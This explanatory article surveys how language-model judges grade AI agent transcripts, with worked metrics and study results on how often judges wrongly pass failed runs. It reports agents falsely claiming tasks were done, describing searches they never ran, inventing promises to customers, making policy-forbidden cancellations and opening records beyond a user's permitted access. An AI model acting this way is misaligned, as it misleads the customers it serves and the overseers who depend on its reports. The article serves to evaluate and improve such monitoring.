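# LLM judges of AI agent transcripts: reliability, misleading agent narration and abstention

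## What an agent transcript contains and how a model grades it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools or operating a screen, until it stops and reports back. An LLM judge, which some papers call a verifier, is a language model that reads the record of such a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Developers use judges to score agents on benchmarks and to choose runs to train on. Companies also use them to monitor agents that serve customers. If a judge wrongly passes failed runs and a developer trains on them, the next agent learns to fail in the same way.

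A transcript, or trajectory, is the record of an agent's run. In the invented example below, a travel site customer wants to cancel a hotel booking.

| | Entry | Part of the transcript | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to cancel booking H-318 | Request | Customer |
| 2 | Announces that it will look the booking up first | Narration | Agent |
| 3 | Calls the lookup tool for H-318 | Action | Agent |
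| 4 | Status active, free cancellation until 6 p.m. today | Tool result | Booking system |
| 5 | Notes that the booking qualifies for free cancellation | Narration | Agent |
| 6 | Calls the cancellation tool for H-318 | Action | Agent |
| 7 | Request received, awaiting the hotel's confirmation | Tool result | Booking system |
| 8 | Tells the customer that the booking is cancelled | Final message, also narration | Agent |

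The agent wrote five of the eight entries. Three of those are narration, which is anything the agent writes about its own work, from a plan to a closing message. Entry 8 reports the room as cancelled, but entry 7 does not support this, because the hotel has not confirmed the cancellation. If it never does, the customer will pay for the room. A false success is a run in which the agent says the task is done when it is not.

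*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents a web agent's transcript as a sequence, T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, …, oₙ}, where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action, and each r is the agent's stated reason for that action. The browser, B, produces the next observation from the current page and the action alone, oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ), so the agent can write anything in r without changing the page. Other definitions leave r out. For example, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a run by its screenshots and actions only.

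### Oracles, and why most deployed agents lack one

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An oracle is a check that determines success without relying on the agent's narration. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple oracle from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, in which a program compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database with the hash of a correct one. For coding agents, the oracle is usually a test suite. In the hotel example, it would be a query that finds H-318 still active.

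An oracle can check for the correct end state only after somebody has worked out what that state is. Benchmark authors do this for each task, but a travel site receives requests that nobody has solved in advance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) points out that a deployed service, unlike a benchmark, has no oracle, so it has a model read the transcript instead. Reference answers also become outdated. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions.

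For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed teams whose agents were in production or pilot use. They found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because suitable ones were scarce and hard to build. These percentages are rough, because the sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks and dates from 2025. People can read only a limited number of runs, and about a quarter of the surveyed systems served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day. The main reason to use a model as a judge is that it can read every run.

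An oracle can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 was graded as failing a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the reference solution.

### Three kinds of task

How much an oracle can verify depends on the task. A state-changing task alters something outside the agent, such as a booking or a file, which a program can inspect afterwards. A read-only task, such as looking up a fare or correctly refusing a request, changes nothing outside the agent. An open-ended task has many acceptable results and no single reference answer.

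The first two kinds are easy to tell apart in τ²-bench, which separates tools that only read data from those that write it. Im classified a task as requiring a write if its reference solution contained at least one write action. Many tasks require none because company policy requires the agent to refuse. In those tasks, the correct final database is identical to the starting one, so comparing databases cannot distinguish a correct refusal from a run in which the agent did nothing or misquoted the policy while refusing.

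Many web tasks are open-ended. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) assembled 643 tasks on 15 websites for *WebVoyager* and could write a complete, stable list of answers for only 22.3% of them. The rest required summaries, had too many valid answers to list, or depended on live information such as ticket prices.

The kinds overlap. An agent that writes a market report into a shared folder has changed the environment's state. A program can confirm that the file exists, but not that the report is good. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, uses programs to compute whatever can be determined from the environment's state, and uses an LLM judge to grade only natural-language outcomes and the quality of the interaction.

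### The judge call

In its simplest form, a judge is one call to a model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to grade, C is the context (instructions and perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict.

Lù and colleagues published the full prompt of such a judge. It begins with a statement that the model specialises in judging web agents, followed by four questions: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, how close to optimal the run was, and whether the agent went round in circles. The prompt then gives the user's goal and, for every step, the page address, the action and the agent's reasoning. It ends with a screenshot of the final page and its accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), though the researchers also ran versions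 with only one of the two. The model writes out its reasoning and then puts each answer between fixed tags, so that a program can extract the verdict.

This prompt includes the agent's reasoning alongside its actions. A judge of this type, grading the hotel run, would read that the booking qualifies for free cancellation and that the agent has cancelled it. It would have to detect without help that "awaiting confirmation" does not mean "cancelled".

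Verdicts take several forms. The judge in NNetNav, an earlier web-agent project, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and a program counts 4 or more as success. Im asked the judge for a pass or fail with a rationale, called it twice on each run, and counted a split decision as a pass. Other judges use a rubric, a list of requirements that are graded separately. For the hotel run, the requirements might be that the agent cancelled the right booking and that it told the customer the truth about the refund.

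The method began with chatbots. In 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution, because rule-based programs could not score open-ended replies. In January 2024, He and colleagues applied the method to web agents using GPT-4V, a model that accepts images. It received the task, the agent's response and screenshots of the run, and returned a yes or no. Later in 2024, *Agent-as-a-Judge* replaced the single model call with a grading agent and tested it on 55 code-generation tasks. In April 2025 Xue and colleagues published WebJudge, which selects the relevant screenshots, and Lù and colleagues released 1,302 expert-labelled runs for testing judges. Much of the work since then has gone into judges with tools. A log may lack the decisive file or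 database record, as You and colleagues point out, and a judge that sees only the log cannot retrieve it. In *VeriCUA* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues let their judge inspect the machine itself after the agent has stopped.

### What different judges read

Judges differ a good deal in what they read. Rosset and colleagues compared the inputs of WebVoyager, WebJudge and their own Universal Verifier, which grades each run against a rubric written for the task. Other designs fall outside the range they compared. The checker in *StateAct* (2026), a system for long computer tasks, never sees anything the agent wrote about its work.

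| Judge | Final answer | Screenshots | Action history | Live environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat judge, by Zheng and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| WebVoyager, by He and colleagues | Yes | All, or the last 30 if there are too many | No | No |
| WebJudge, by Xue and colleagues | No | The most relevant | Full | No |
| Universal Verifier, by Rosset and colleagues | Yes | The most relevant for each criterion | Full | No |
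| Transcript judge, by Im | Yes | No | Full, with tool results | No |
| VeriCUA (online), by Sun and colleagues | Only as a claim to check | Recorded and fresh | Where recorded | Yes |
| Finish gate, in *StateAct* | No | No | No | Yes |

A judge that receives only the final answer uses little compute, but it cannot distinguish a price that the agent found from one that it made up. Screenshots help, but it is hard to decide how many to supply. The last one alone may not show a filter that the agent set ten steps earlier, while the full set from a long run can be more than the model can take in. WebJudge therefore has a model list the key requirements of the task, score every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and then judge the run from the high-scoring screenshots and the action history. This requires an extra model call for each screenshot, which adds up on long runs.

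Designers disagree about whether a judge should see the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out, partly because some agents don't return one and partly because it often contains hallucinations, statements with no basis in what the agent saw. Rosset and colleagues include it but give the screenshots priority when the two conflict. Leaving the answer out is a sensible defence against hallucinations when the task is to change something. But when the task is to look something up, a judge that doesn't see the answer could pass an agent that opened the right page but reported the wrong price.

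The finish gate in *StateAct* judges the agent's work from the environment alone. It receives the task instruction and access to the machine with editing blocked, but not the agent's messages or the expected values. Given the hotel task, a gate like this would query the booking, find it active and send the agent back to work. It could not check a task that only asks the agent to report a fare, because that leaves nothing on the machine to inspect. It also needs the environment to be in the state the agent left it, so it cannot grade old logs once that environment has changed or been deleted. Sun and colleagues combine the recorded run, the current screen, and stored files and databases. These sources can disagree, for instance when a screen shows edited text that the agent never saved.

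### Measuring a judge

Researchers test a judge on transcripts whose true results they know from an oracle or from human labels. For example, the judge might score 100 runs as high, middle or low.

| Judge's score | Truly succeeded | Truly failed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 |
| Middle | 18 | 10 |
| Low | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

If high and middle both count as a pass, the judge passes 68 runs, of which 54 succeeded and 14 failed. The usual measures follow from these counts:

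- Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded: 54/68 = 0.79.
- Recall is the share of true successes that the judge passes: 54/60 = 0.90. Papers often combine it with precision into F1, their harmonic mean, here 0.84.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the judge passes: 14/40 = 0.35.
- Raw agreement is the share of all runs on which the verdict is right: (54 + 26)/100 = 0.80.

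Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when most runs have the same outcome. A judge that passed every run here would score 0.60 without reading the transcripts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, which is what a judge that passes every run gets. The judge here passes 68% of runs and 60% truly succeeded, so unrelated verdicts would match the truth at a rate of 0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.536. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) = 0.57.

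Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. In the example, 21% of the runs the judge passes are failures, but the judge passes 35% of all failed runs. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the judge graded an agent that succeeded in 20 runs out of 100, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would pass 18 successes and 28 failures, and its precision would drop to 0.39.

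All these figures depend on the pass mark. If only high scores count as a pass, the false positive rate falls to 0.10 and recall to 0.60. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across every possible pass mark. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so a judge that scored at random would get 0.5. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The success scores higher in 1,764 of them and ties in 480, so the AUROC is (1,764 + 240)/2,400 = 0.835.

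Each of these numbers measures agreement with the reference labels, which can be wrong. Lù and colleagues describe a task in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If an agent answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, the benchmark's rule fails the run because it accepts only the park's name. If a judge correctly passes that run, its verdict counts as a false positive.

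## How well judges' verdicts match people and recorded outcomes

Repeatability is how often a judge returns the same verdict when it grades the same run again, and validity is how often the verdict is right, measured against an oracle or people's labels. Repeatability is easy to measure because it takes only a second call to the model, but it is a weak test, since a judge that passed every run, including the failed ones, would score 100%.

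A harder test than grading identical input twice is to change something that should make no difference. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, choose the better of two text answers, then choose again with their order swapped. The model chose the same answer both times in 63% of English comparisons and 48% of Swahili ones. These figures are rough because KC used only ten source answers per language.

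### Repeatability and validity on τ²-bench

Im measured both properties on τ²-bench in November 2026. Two agents, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent tried every task three times under each of four set-ups, which differed in the safeguards that could step in before a database write. That made 2,160 episodes, where an episode is one customer's request from start to finish. Four evaluators graded all of them:

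- the benchmark's own scoring against a reference solution
- an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the transcript without the reference solution or the company's policy
- the same judge with the full policy document added to its prompt
- a "boundary evaluator", a simple rule about database writes that makes no model call.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 56.2%. The counts below follow from Im's figures.

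| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that the benchmark failed. It passed 92% of the episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed fewer than 2% of those that the benchmark passed. Its overall agreement with the benchmark was barely higher than the 53.4% that a judge would get by passing every episode, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.07.

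Benchmark scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the episodes by hand without seeing any evaluator's verdict. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. Im then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. The table shows each evaluator's agreement with the final labels.

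| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Judge without policy | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

People judged that the agent mishandled the request in about 43% of episodes. The judge passed about 92% of those, or 39.9% of all episodes. It also passed about 92% of the episodes that failed the benchmark's scoring, so mistakes in the benchmark's reference solutions can't explain the judge's wrong passes.

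The policy column deserves less weight because the two annotators often disagreed on this question. They agreed on 65% of episodes at first and on 74% after settling on a narrower criterion, with a kappa of 0.31. None of the evaluators did better than a rule of always answering "yes". The study covers two customer-service domains and judges from a single vendor, and its author was one of the two annotators.

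### A check that needs one bit of information

In one of Im's episodes, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that policy forbids it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run. Forbidden writes like this one occurred in 11.1% of the episodes run without safeguards. Almost all were in the airline domain, where many tasks require the agent to refuse.

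The hand-labelled sample contained 11 forbidden writes. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit a length limit, which might have hidden the evidence, so he repeated the test with full transcripts. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it.

The boundary evaluator compares two yes-or-no facts, whether the task called for a write and whether one took place.

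| | A write took place | No write took place |
|---|---|---|
| Task called for a write | Pass | Fail: missed action |
| Task called for no write | Fail: forbidden write | Pass: correct refusal |

The boundary evaluator caught all 11 forbidden writes, but the definitions guarantee that score. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write when the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the benchmark expected no write, and the evaluator's rule fails every episode with an unexpected write. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which the annotators found the decision about changing data wrong. The boundary evaluator caught 24 of them, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and the judge without the policy caught 8. In most of the episodes the boundary evaluator missed, the agent was right to change data but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. For example, the rule would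 pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking for a customer who was entitled to a cancellation.

Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a write is expected. In τ²-bench, the reference solution provides this information. Im suggests that a deployed service could specify it for each type of request. This would work for requests that never need a write, such as a question about baggage allowance. It is harder for cancellations, because whether to allow one depends on the fare and the timing. A person or program would have to apply the policy to each case, which is much of the work the judge was supposed to do.

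### Stronger judges and the policy document

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from April 2025, so Im also tried two stronger models on the 120 labelled episodes, using full transcripts. The annotators found 55 of these episodes correct on all three questions.

| Judge | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement on whether the request was handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
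| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, was clearly better than GPT-4.1 mini when neither had the policy. Its wrong passes and wrong fails were about equally common. It still passed more than half of the forbidden writes and did not beat the boundary evaluator's 76.6%.

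With the policy document, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but also marked 40 of the 55 correct episodes as failures. The document made Sol stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

The cause is unclear. Sol may have misapplied the policy, or it may have used a stricter standard than the annotators, who counted an agent as compliant if the final state obeyed the policy, even if the agent had broken a rule earlier and then corrected itself. In either case, a team that tested this judge only on forbidden writes would have concluded that it made no errors.

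### A judge that agrees with people

Other researchers report much better results. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 tasks built from agent skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as checking a bibliography. Its judge, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, reads the transcript, inspects the files the agent left behind and grades each requirement separately.

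Li and colleagues ran the judge twice on 50 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had attempted and compared its verdicts with human judgements on 941 requirements. The judge agreed with people on about 96% of them, with a kappa of 0.90. Each run differed from the human judgements on 3.4% to 3.6% of decisions, about as often as the two runs differed from each other (3.3%).

The 96% figure is for single requirements, and judging whole tasks is harder. Under strict scoring, an agent must meet every requirement, and the median task has eight for the finished work alone. If a judge were wrong on 3.5% of requirements and its errors were independent, it would make at least one wrong decision on about a quarter of eight-requirement tasks. In practice, the judge's totals were close to people's. When Opus 4.8 had the skill to follow, people found that it met every requirement for the finished work on 54% of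 tasks, and the two judge runs found 52% and 56%. The totals could be this close even if the judge was wrong on some tasks, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The result also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same runs, it gave Opus 4.8 a score of 30%, compared with 52% from GPT-5.5. It also scored two other agents 12 to 14 points lower than GPT-5.5 had, but the ranking of the three agents stayed the same. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage in interpreting the tasks and requirements because it had drafted them, though two experts then edited them.

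### Why the results differ so much

The judges in Im's main experiment and *SkillForgeBench* differed in at least three ways. Im's judge saw only a transcript, while the *SkillForgeBench* judge, GPT-5.5, could also open the finished files. Im asked for one overall verdict, while Li and colleagues asked about narrow requirements with explicit conditions for passing. The models were also more than a generation apart. Because these all changed at once, comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered most.

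*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separated some of these effects in a simulated support desk. A scripted agent handled 100 requests correctly, and a program then made 300 altered versions of those runs, each with one known fault. One type of fault was a refund issued without the required eligibility check. The refund and the reply to the customer could both still be correct, so the fault showed only in the agent's steps.

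A 14-billion-parameter judge model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 45% of the faults that left the outcome intact, but it also flagged 33% of the fault-free runs. For four of the six fault types, the reply was identical to the one in the fault-free run, so the judge could not distinguish the two runs. When Mohammadi subtracted the judge's flag rate on the matching fault-free runs, the 45% fell to about 5 percentage points.

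The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one, flagging 77% of these faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs. To separate the effect of seeing every step from the effect of the instruction, Mohammadi also showed the model every step but asked only about the reply. For the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the table gives the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on the matching fault-free runs.

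| What the judge saw | What it had to check | Difference in flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | The reply | 0 |
| Every step | The reply | 69 points |
| Every step | Each step | 100 points |

Most of the gain came from showing the judge the steps, and the rest came from telling it to check them. The choice of model mattered just as much. An 8-billion-parameter model given the full record and the same instruction flagged every fault-free run, which made its verdicts useless. The support desk is much tidier than real work and its faults are artificial, so these results show what can matter, but not how much it would matter elsewhere.

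Using a stronger model as the judge does not always improve agreement. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six judges graded agents' sequences of tool calls for 3,808 requests. They scored four aspects, including the choice of tools and their order, and a program scored the same aspects against a known correct sequence. When requests were vaguely worded and the judges could not see the correct sequence, their scores agreed with the program's by 69% to 85%, depending on the agent. These percentages give credit for near misses, so they are not accuracy rates. For any one agent, the six judges' percentages were within about four points of each other, although the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to frontier systems.

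More specific criteria helped in one of two tests. Giving a judge separate instructions for each aspect, instead of a free-form prompt, raised its match with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and agent, the gain was smaller, and the free-form prompt did slightly better on the hardest requests. Showing judges the correct sequence also had mixed effects. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on average because they marked down valid sequences that used a different order.

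Verma and colleagues also found that agreement between judges is a poor sign that their scores are valid. Pairs of judges gave the same score 79% of the time when they had the correct sequence and 93% of the time when they did not. Agreement was higher without the correct sequence because that prompt told judges to start from full marks. Combining all six judges was no better than using the best one alone.

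### The defects that judges miss most

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels and found that no single judge was consistently best, and that the rule-based checks built into existing benchmarks undercounted successes. The labels covered success, side effects and repetition. Unlike several studies from 2026, it did not break down which kinds of failure the judges overlooked.

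The hardest defects to catch show up only when the judge compares one part of the record with another, or with a rule. Forbidden writes in a polite conversation are one example. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found others in 931 labelled runs of phone agents across 68 apps. They tested six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple judge given 48 evenly spaced screenshots from each run matched or nearly matched the more elaborate methods. The labels limit how precisely the best judges can be ranked, since pairs of annotators agreed on only 88% of runs before discussing their differences.

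Whether the judges erred by passing failed runs or by failing successful ones depended largely on the model. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods had graded wrongly. The judges had passed a failed run in 71 of the 78 cases with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and had failed a successful run in 30 of the 48 cases with GPT-5 mini.

Qwen erred mainly when the agent had ignored a constraint, such as finding the *nearest* car park (27 cases), or had completed only part of the task (27 cases). In another 17 cases, the final screen looked right, but the judges had not checked the answer itself. GPT-5 mini most often erred by relying on the last screenshot and overlooking a success earlier in the run.

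Judges of conversations also have to remember what happened several turns ago. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To grade the reply, a judge has to compare the allergy with the contents of the cart. Zhang and colleagues rate the judge as moderately good at catching faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, but poor or worse at catching faults that span several turns.

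Their more dramatic headline figures describe the whole quality-control system, not just the judge. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems. The release gate, the automatic check that determines whether a version can ship, caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

Much of this happened because the gate never used the judge's scores. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge's rubric had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of the 114 notes ended up under brand voice.

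So the zero does not show that the model failed to detect the defects. The 125 notes are not proof that it detected them either, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many were correct. Human review also has gaps. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common.

A judge that checks the agent's actions carefully can also miss unsupported statements. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but only 9 of 50 invented promises to the customer. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time and almost never flagged the other three.

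KC proposes nine ways to damage a correct transcript to test judges, such as removing a step or inserting a call to a nonexistent tool. *BabelJudge* reports no results for these tests, so it does not show how often judges miss errors in agent transcripts.

### The same judge on weak and strong agents

A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so the same judge is more trustworthy on some agents than on others. Suppose a judge passes 90% of true successes and 20% of failures. The table shows how it would grade 100 runs from a weak agent and 100 from a strong one.

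| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 20 | 80 |
| Successes passed | 18 | 72 |
| Failures passed | 16 | 4 |
| Total passed | 34 | 76 |
| Share of passes that are right | 53% | 95% |
| Total failed | 66 | 24 |
| Share of fails that are right | 97% | 67% |

A pass for the weak agent is correct only slightly more than half the time, while a pass for the strong agent is usually correct. Fails are more reliable for the weak agent, and a third of the strong agent's fails are mistakes. The judge also understates the gap between the agents' pass rates, putting it at 42 points when it is really 60. Known error rates can be used to correct for this, as a later section explains.

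The same arithmetic makes it hard to monitor for rare faults. Mohammadi calculated that if 5% of runs had a fault, only 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be right. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free runs, which suggests that all its flags would be right. But that result is also compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%, and at that rate only 55% of its flags would be right.

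Which errors matter most depends on what the verdicts are used for. When Wang and colleagues used judges to rank agents, a judge's precision did not predict how closely its ranking matched the one based on human labels. F1, which combines precision and recall, predicted this well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Training may be different, because each wrong pass rewards a failed run. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with rewards from different sources and measured its best success rate on a set of easy tasks. The agent trained with a rule-based checker reached 54.6%, while the one trained with the most accurate judge reached 45.4%. Two other judges were equally accurate overall, but the agent trained with the one that had 94% precision reached 42.6%, and the agent trained with the one that had 80% precision reached 39.9%. This difference is at best weak evidence that precision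 matters, since the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

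## Grading tasks that change nothing or have no single right answer

In a read-only task, such as looking something up, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. A program that compares databases therefore passes every run that writes nothing, even if the agent answered wrongly or did nothing.

The comparison still catches changes the agent should not have made. If a customer only asks about a subscription and the agent cancels it, the two states differ and the run fails. To catch any other fault, a judge needs the agent's answer and the record of how the agent reached it.

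### One lookup, four runs

Suppose that on 10 June a customer asks, "Which of my subscriptions renew this month?" The agent starts with a profile that names three subscriptions but gives no renewal dates. The billing system shows that the newspaper renews on 14 June, the music service on 27 June and the cloud storage on 3 September. The table shows four ways the run could go.

| Run | Agent's reply | Database comparison | Reply against the correct answer | Tool calls |
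|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the records | Newspaper and music | No change | Right | A billing lookup supports the reply |
| Right answer by guess | Newspaper and music | No change | Right | No lookup |
| Wrong answer | Newspaper only | No change | Wrong | A billing lookup contradicts the reply |
| "None found" without a search | No renewals this month | No change | Wrong | No lookup |

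The database comparison gives the same result for all four runs. A judge needs both the reply and the tool calls to tell them apart, because only the reply shows whether the answer was right, and only the tool calls show whether the agent guessed it.

Whether the lucky guess should pass depends on what the grade is for. The customer received correct information, so a count of correct answers should include it. A developer choosing runs to train on should leave it out, because training on it would teach the next agent to guess. Recording two grades, one for whether the answer is right and one for whether the evidence supports it, serves both purposes.

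Benchmarks can check the reply because somebody has worked out the answer in advance. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 web tasks in five languages and uses a program to grade the lookups. The program accepts a reply that contains an expected value and none of the alternatives on an exclusion list. In the subscription example, the list would need to include cloud storage, or an agent could pass by naming all three subscriptions.

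A live service has no such answer key. The tool calls would still support one reply and contradict another, but they would leave the guess and the "none found" reply unsupported. A judge with access to the billing system could look up the dates. Without access, it might do better to return no verdict.

### Refusals, impossible tasks and absences

Sometimes the correct result is that the agent does nothing, and laziness can produce the same result.

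If a customer asks for a refund that company policy forbids and the agent refuses, a judge has to check that the rule exists, that it applies to this purchase and that the agent explained it correctly before passing the refusal. Checking that the rule applies usually requires looking something up, such as the purchase date. Im's boundary evaluator makes none of these checks. When a task calls for no write, it labels any run without one a "correct refusal", even if the agent never replied.

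Impossible tasks have a similar problem. Monjur and colleagues included some in *LOWAGENT*, such as finding an item from a photograph when the shop doesn't stock it. The agent must answer "N/A", which tests whether it invents an answer, but an agent that gave up immediately would also be marked correct. A judge can catch this by checking whether the agent tried, and whether it met a real obstacle or just failed to find the right page.

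A claim that something doesn't exist is the hardest of these cases. One record is enough to prove that a renewal is due in June, but to support the claim that none is due, the agent must have checked everywhere a renewal could be recorded. If the customer had no renewals in June, an agent that answered "none found" without searching would match the answer key, so the comparison would not reveal the missing search.

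The judge therefore has to establish that the agent looked, and that its search could have found the item. Several things can make an empty result worthless:

- The agent searched the wrong account or the wrong month.
- The tool returned an error, which the agent treated as an empty list.
- The agent read only the first page of a longer list.
- The record uses a different name from the search term.

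What an agent can claim after finding nothing depends on where it searched. A billing system holds a complete list of the customer's subscriptions, so a full search can justify the claim that there are none. An agent can't search the whole web, so the record can support only the claim that certain searches found nothing.

### GroundEval: checking the search without a judge

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with a program that checks the agent's tool calls against a list of requirements. The list states where the agent must look, which records it may use and which dates apply. To create the list, a developer runs the agent once while software records its tool calls and drafts the requirements. A person then corrects the draft. GroundEval has three tests.

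| Test | Example question | What the program looks for in the tool calls | Weight of answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Did anyone write a review after this incident? | Searches of the places where the review could be | 30% and 70% |
| Perspective | Could this employee have known on 5 March that a client might leave? | Only records that the employee could open and that existed by then | 40% and 60% |
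| Counterfactual | Would the review have come sooner if staff had resolved the incident earlier? | Evidence of both the cause and the effect | 50% and 50% |

The combined score is S = (wₐA + wₑE)(1 − v)², where A is the answer score, E is the evidence score, and wₐ and wₑ are their weights from the table. The violation rate, v, measures how often the agent's tool calls broke the rules on access or dates. A violation rate of 50% cuts the score to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so an agent can't make up for frequent violations with correct answers.

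Flynt tested an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 96 questions about a simulated company. The company had 72 people and nine record systems, including email and Slack, and its log covered 22,530 events over 60 days. Because the company is simulated, the program has a record of what happened and who could see it.

In the Silence case, the agent had to determine whether a page involving an employee called Jamie was created on 2 March in Confluence, a company wiki. The page existed and was one of 11 items on the list of places to look. The agent never opened it and replied that no such page existed. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the evidence, for an overall score of 0.191.

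Flynt gave the question and the agent's reply to two LLM judges. ChatGPT-5.5 scored the reply 0.85 and Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.9, crediting the agent with having checked all Confluence activity that day. Neither judge had the tool calls or the correct answer. This shows that a judge can mistake a description of a search for an actual search when it cannot check. It is weak evidence about judges that read the whole transcript, and Mohammadi's judge improved greatly once it could see every step.

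In the Perspective case, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The company's rules barred her role from reading meeting transcripts, so the expected answer was no. The agent noticed that Patty had attended another meeting with both colleagues. It opened transcripts that she had no right to read and answered that she could have known. The program recorded seven access violations. The program's rule treats knowing about a discussion as having access to its record. It is applied consistently, but it isn't necessarily a good definition of what Patty could have known, because people also learn things by being in the room or talking to colleagues.

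The published overall score for this run, 0.230, also equals the weighted evidence score (0.6 × 0.384) with no deduction for violations. Under the formula, the run's seven violations should have lowered the score.

In the Counterfactual case, the agent had to decide whether staff would have written a summary of outside contacts if nobody had opened a particular incident. It found the incident ticket, which listed a Slack thread connecting the incident to the summary, but didn't open the thread. It concluded that the two were unrelated because they concerned different topics. The agent scored 0.062 for its answer and 0.637 for its evidence.

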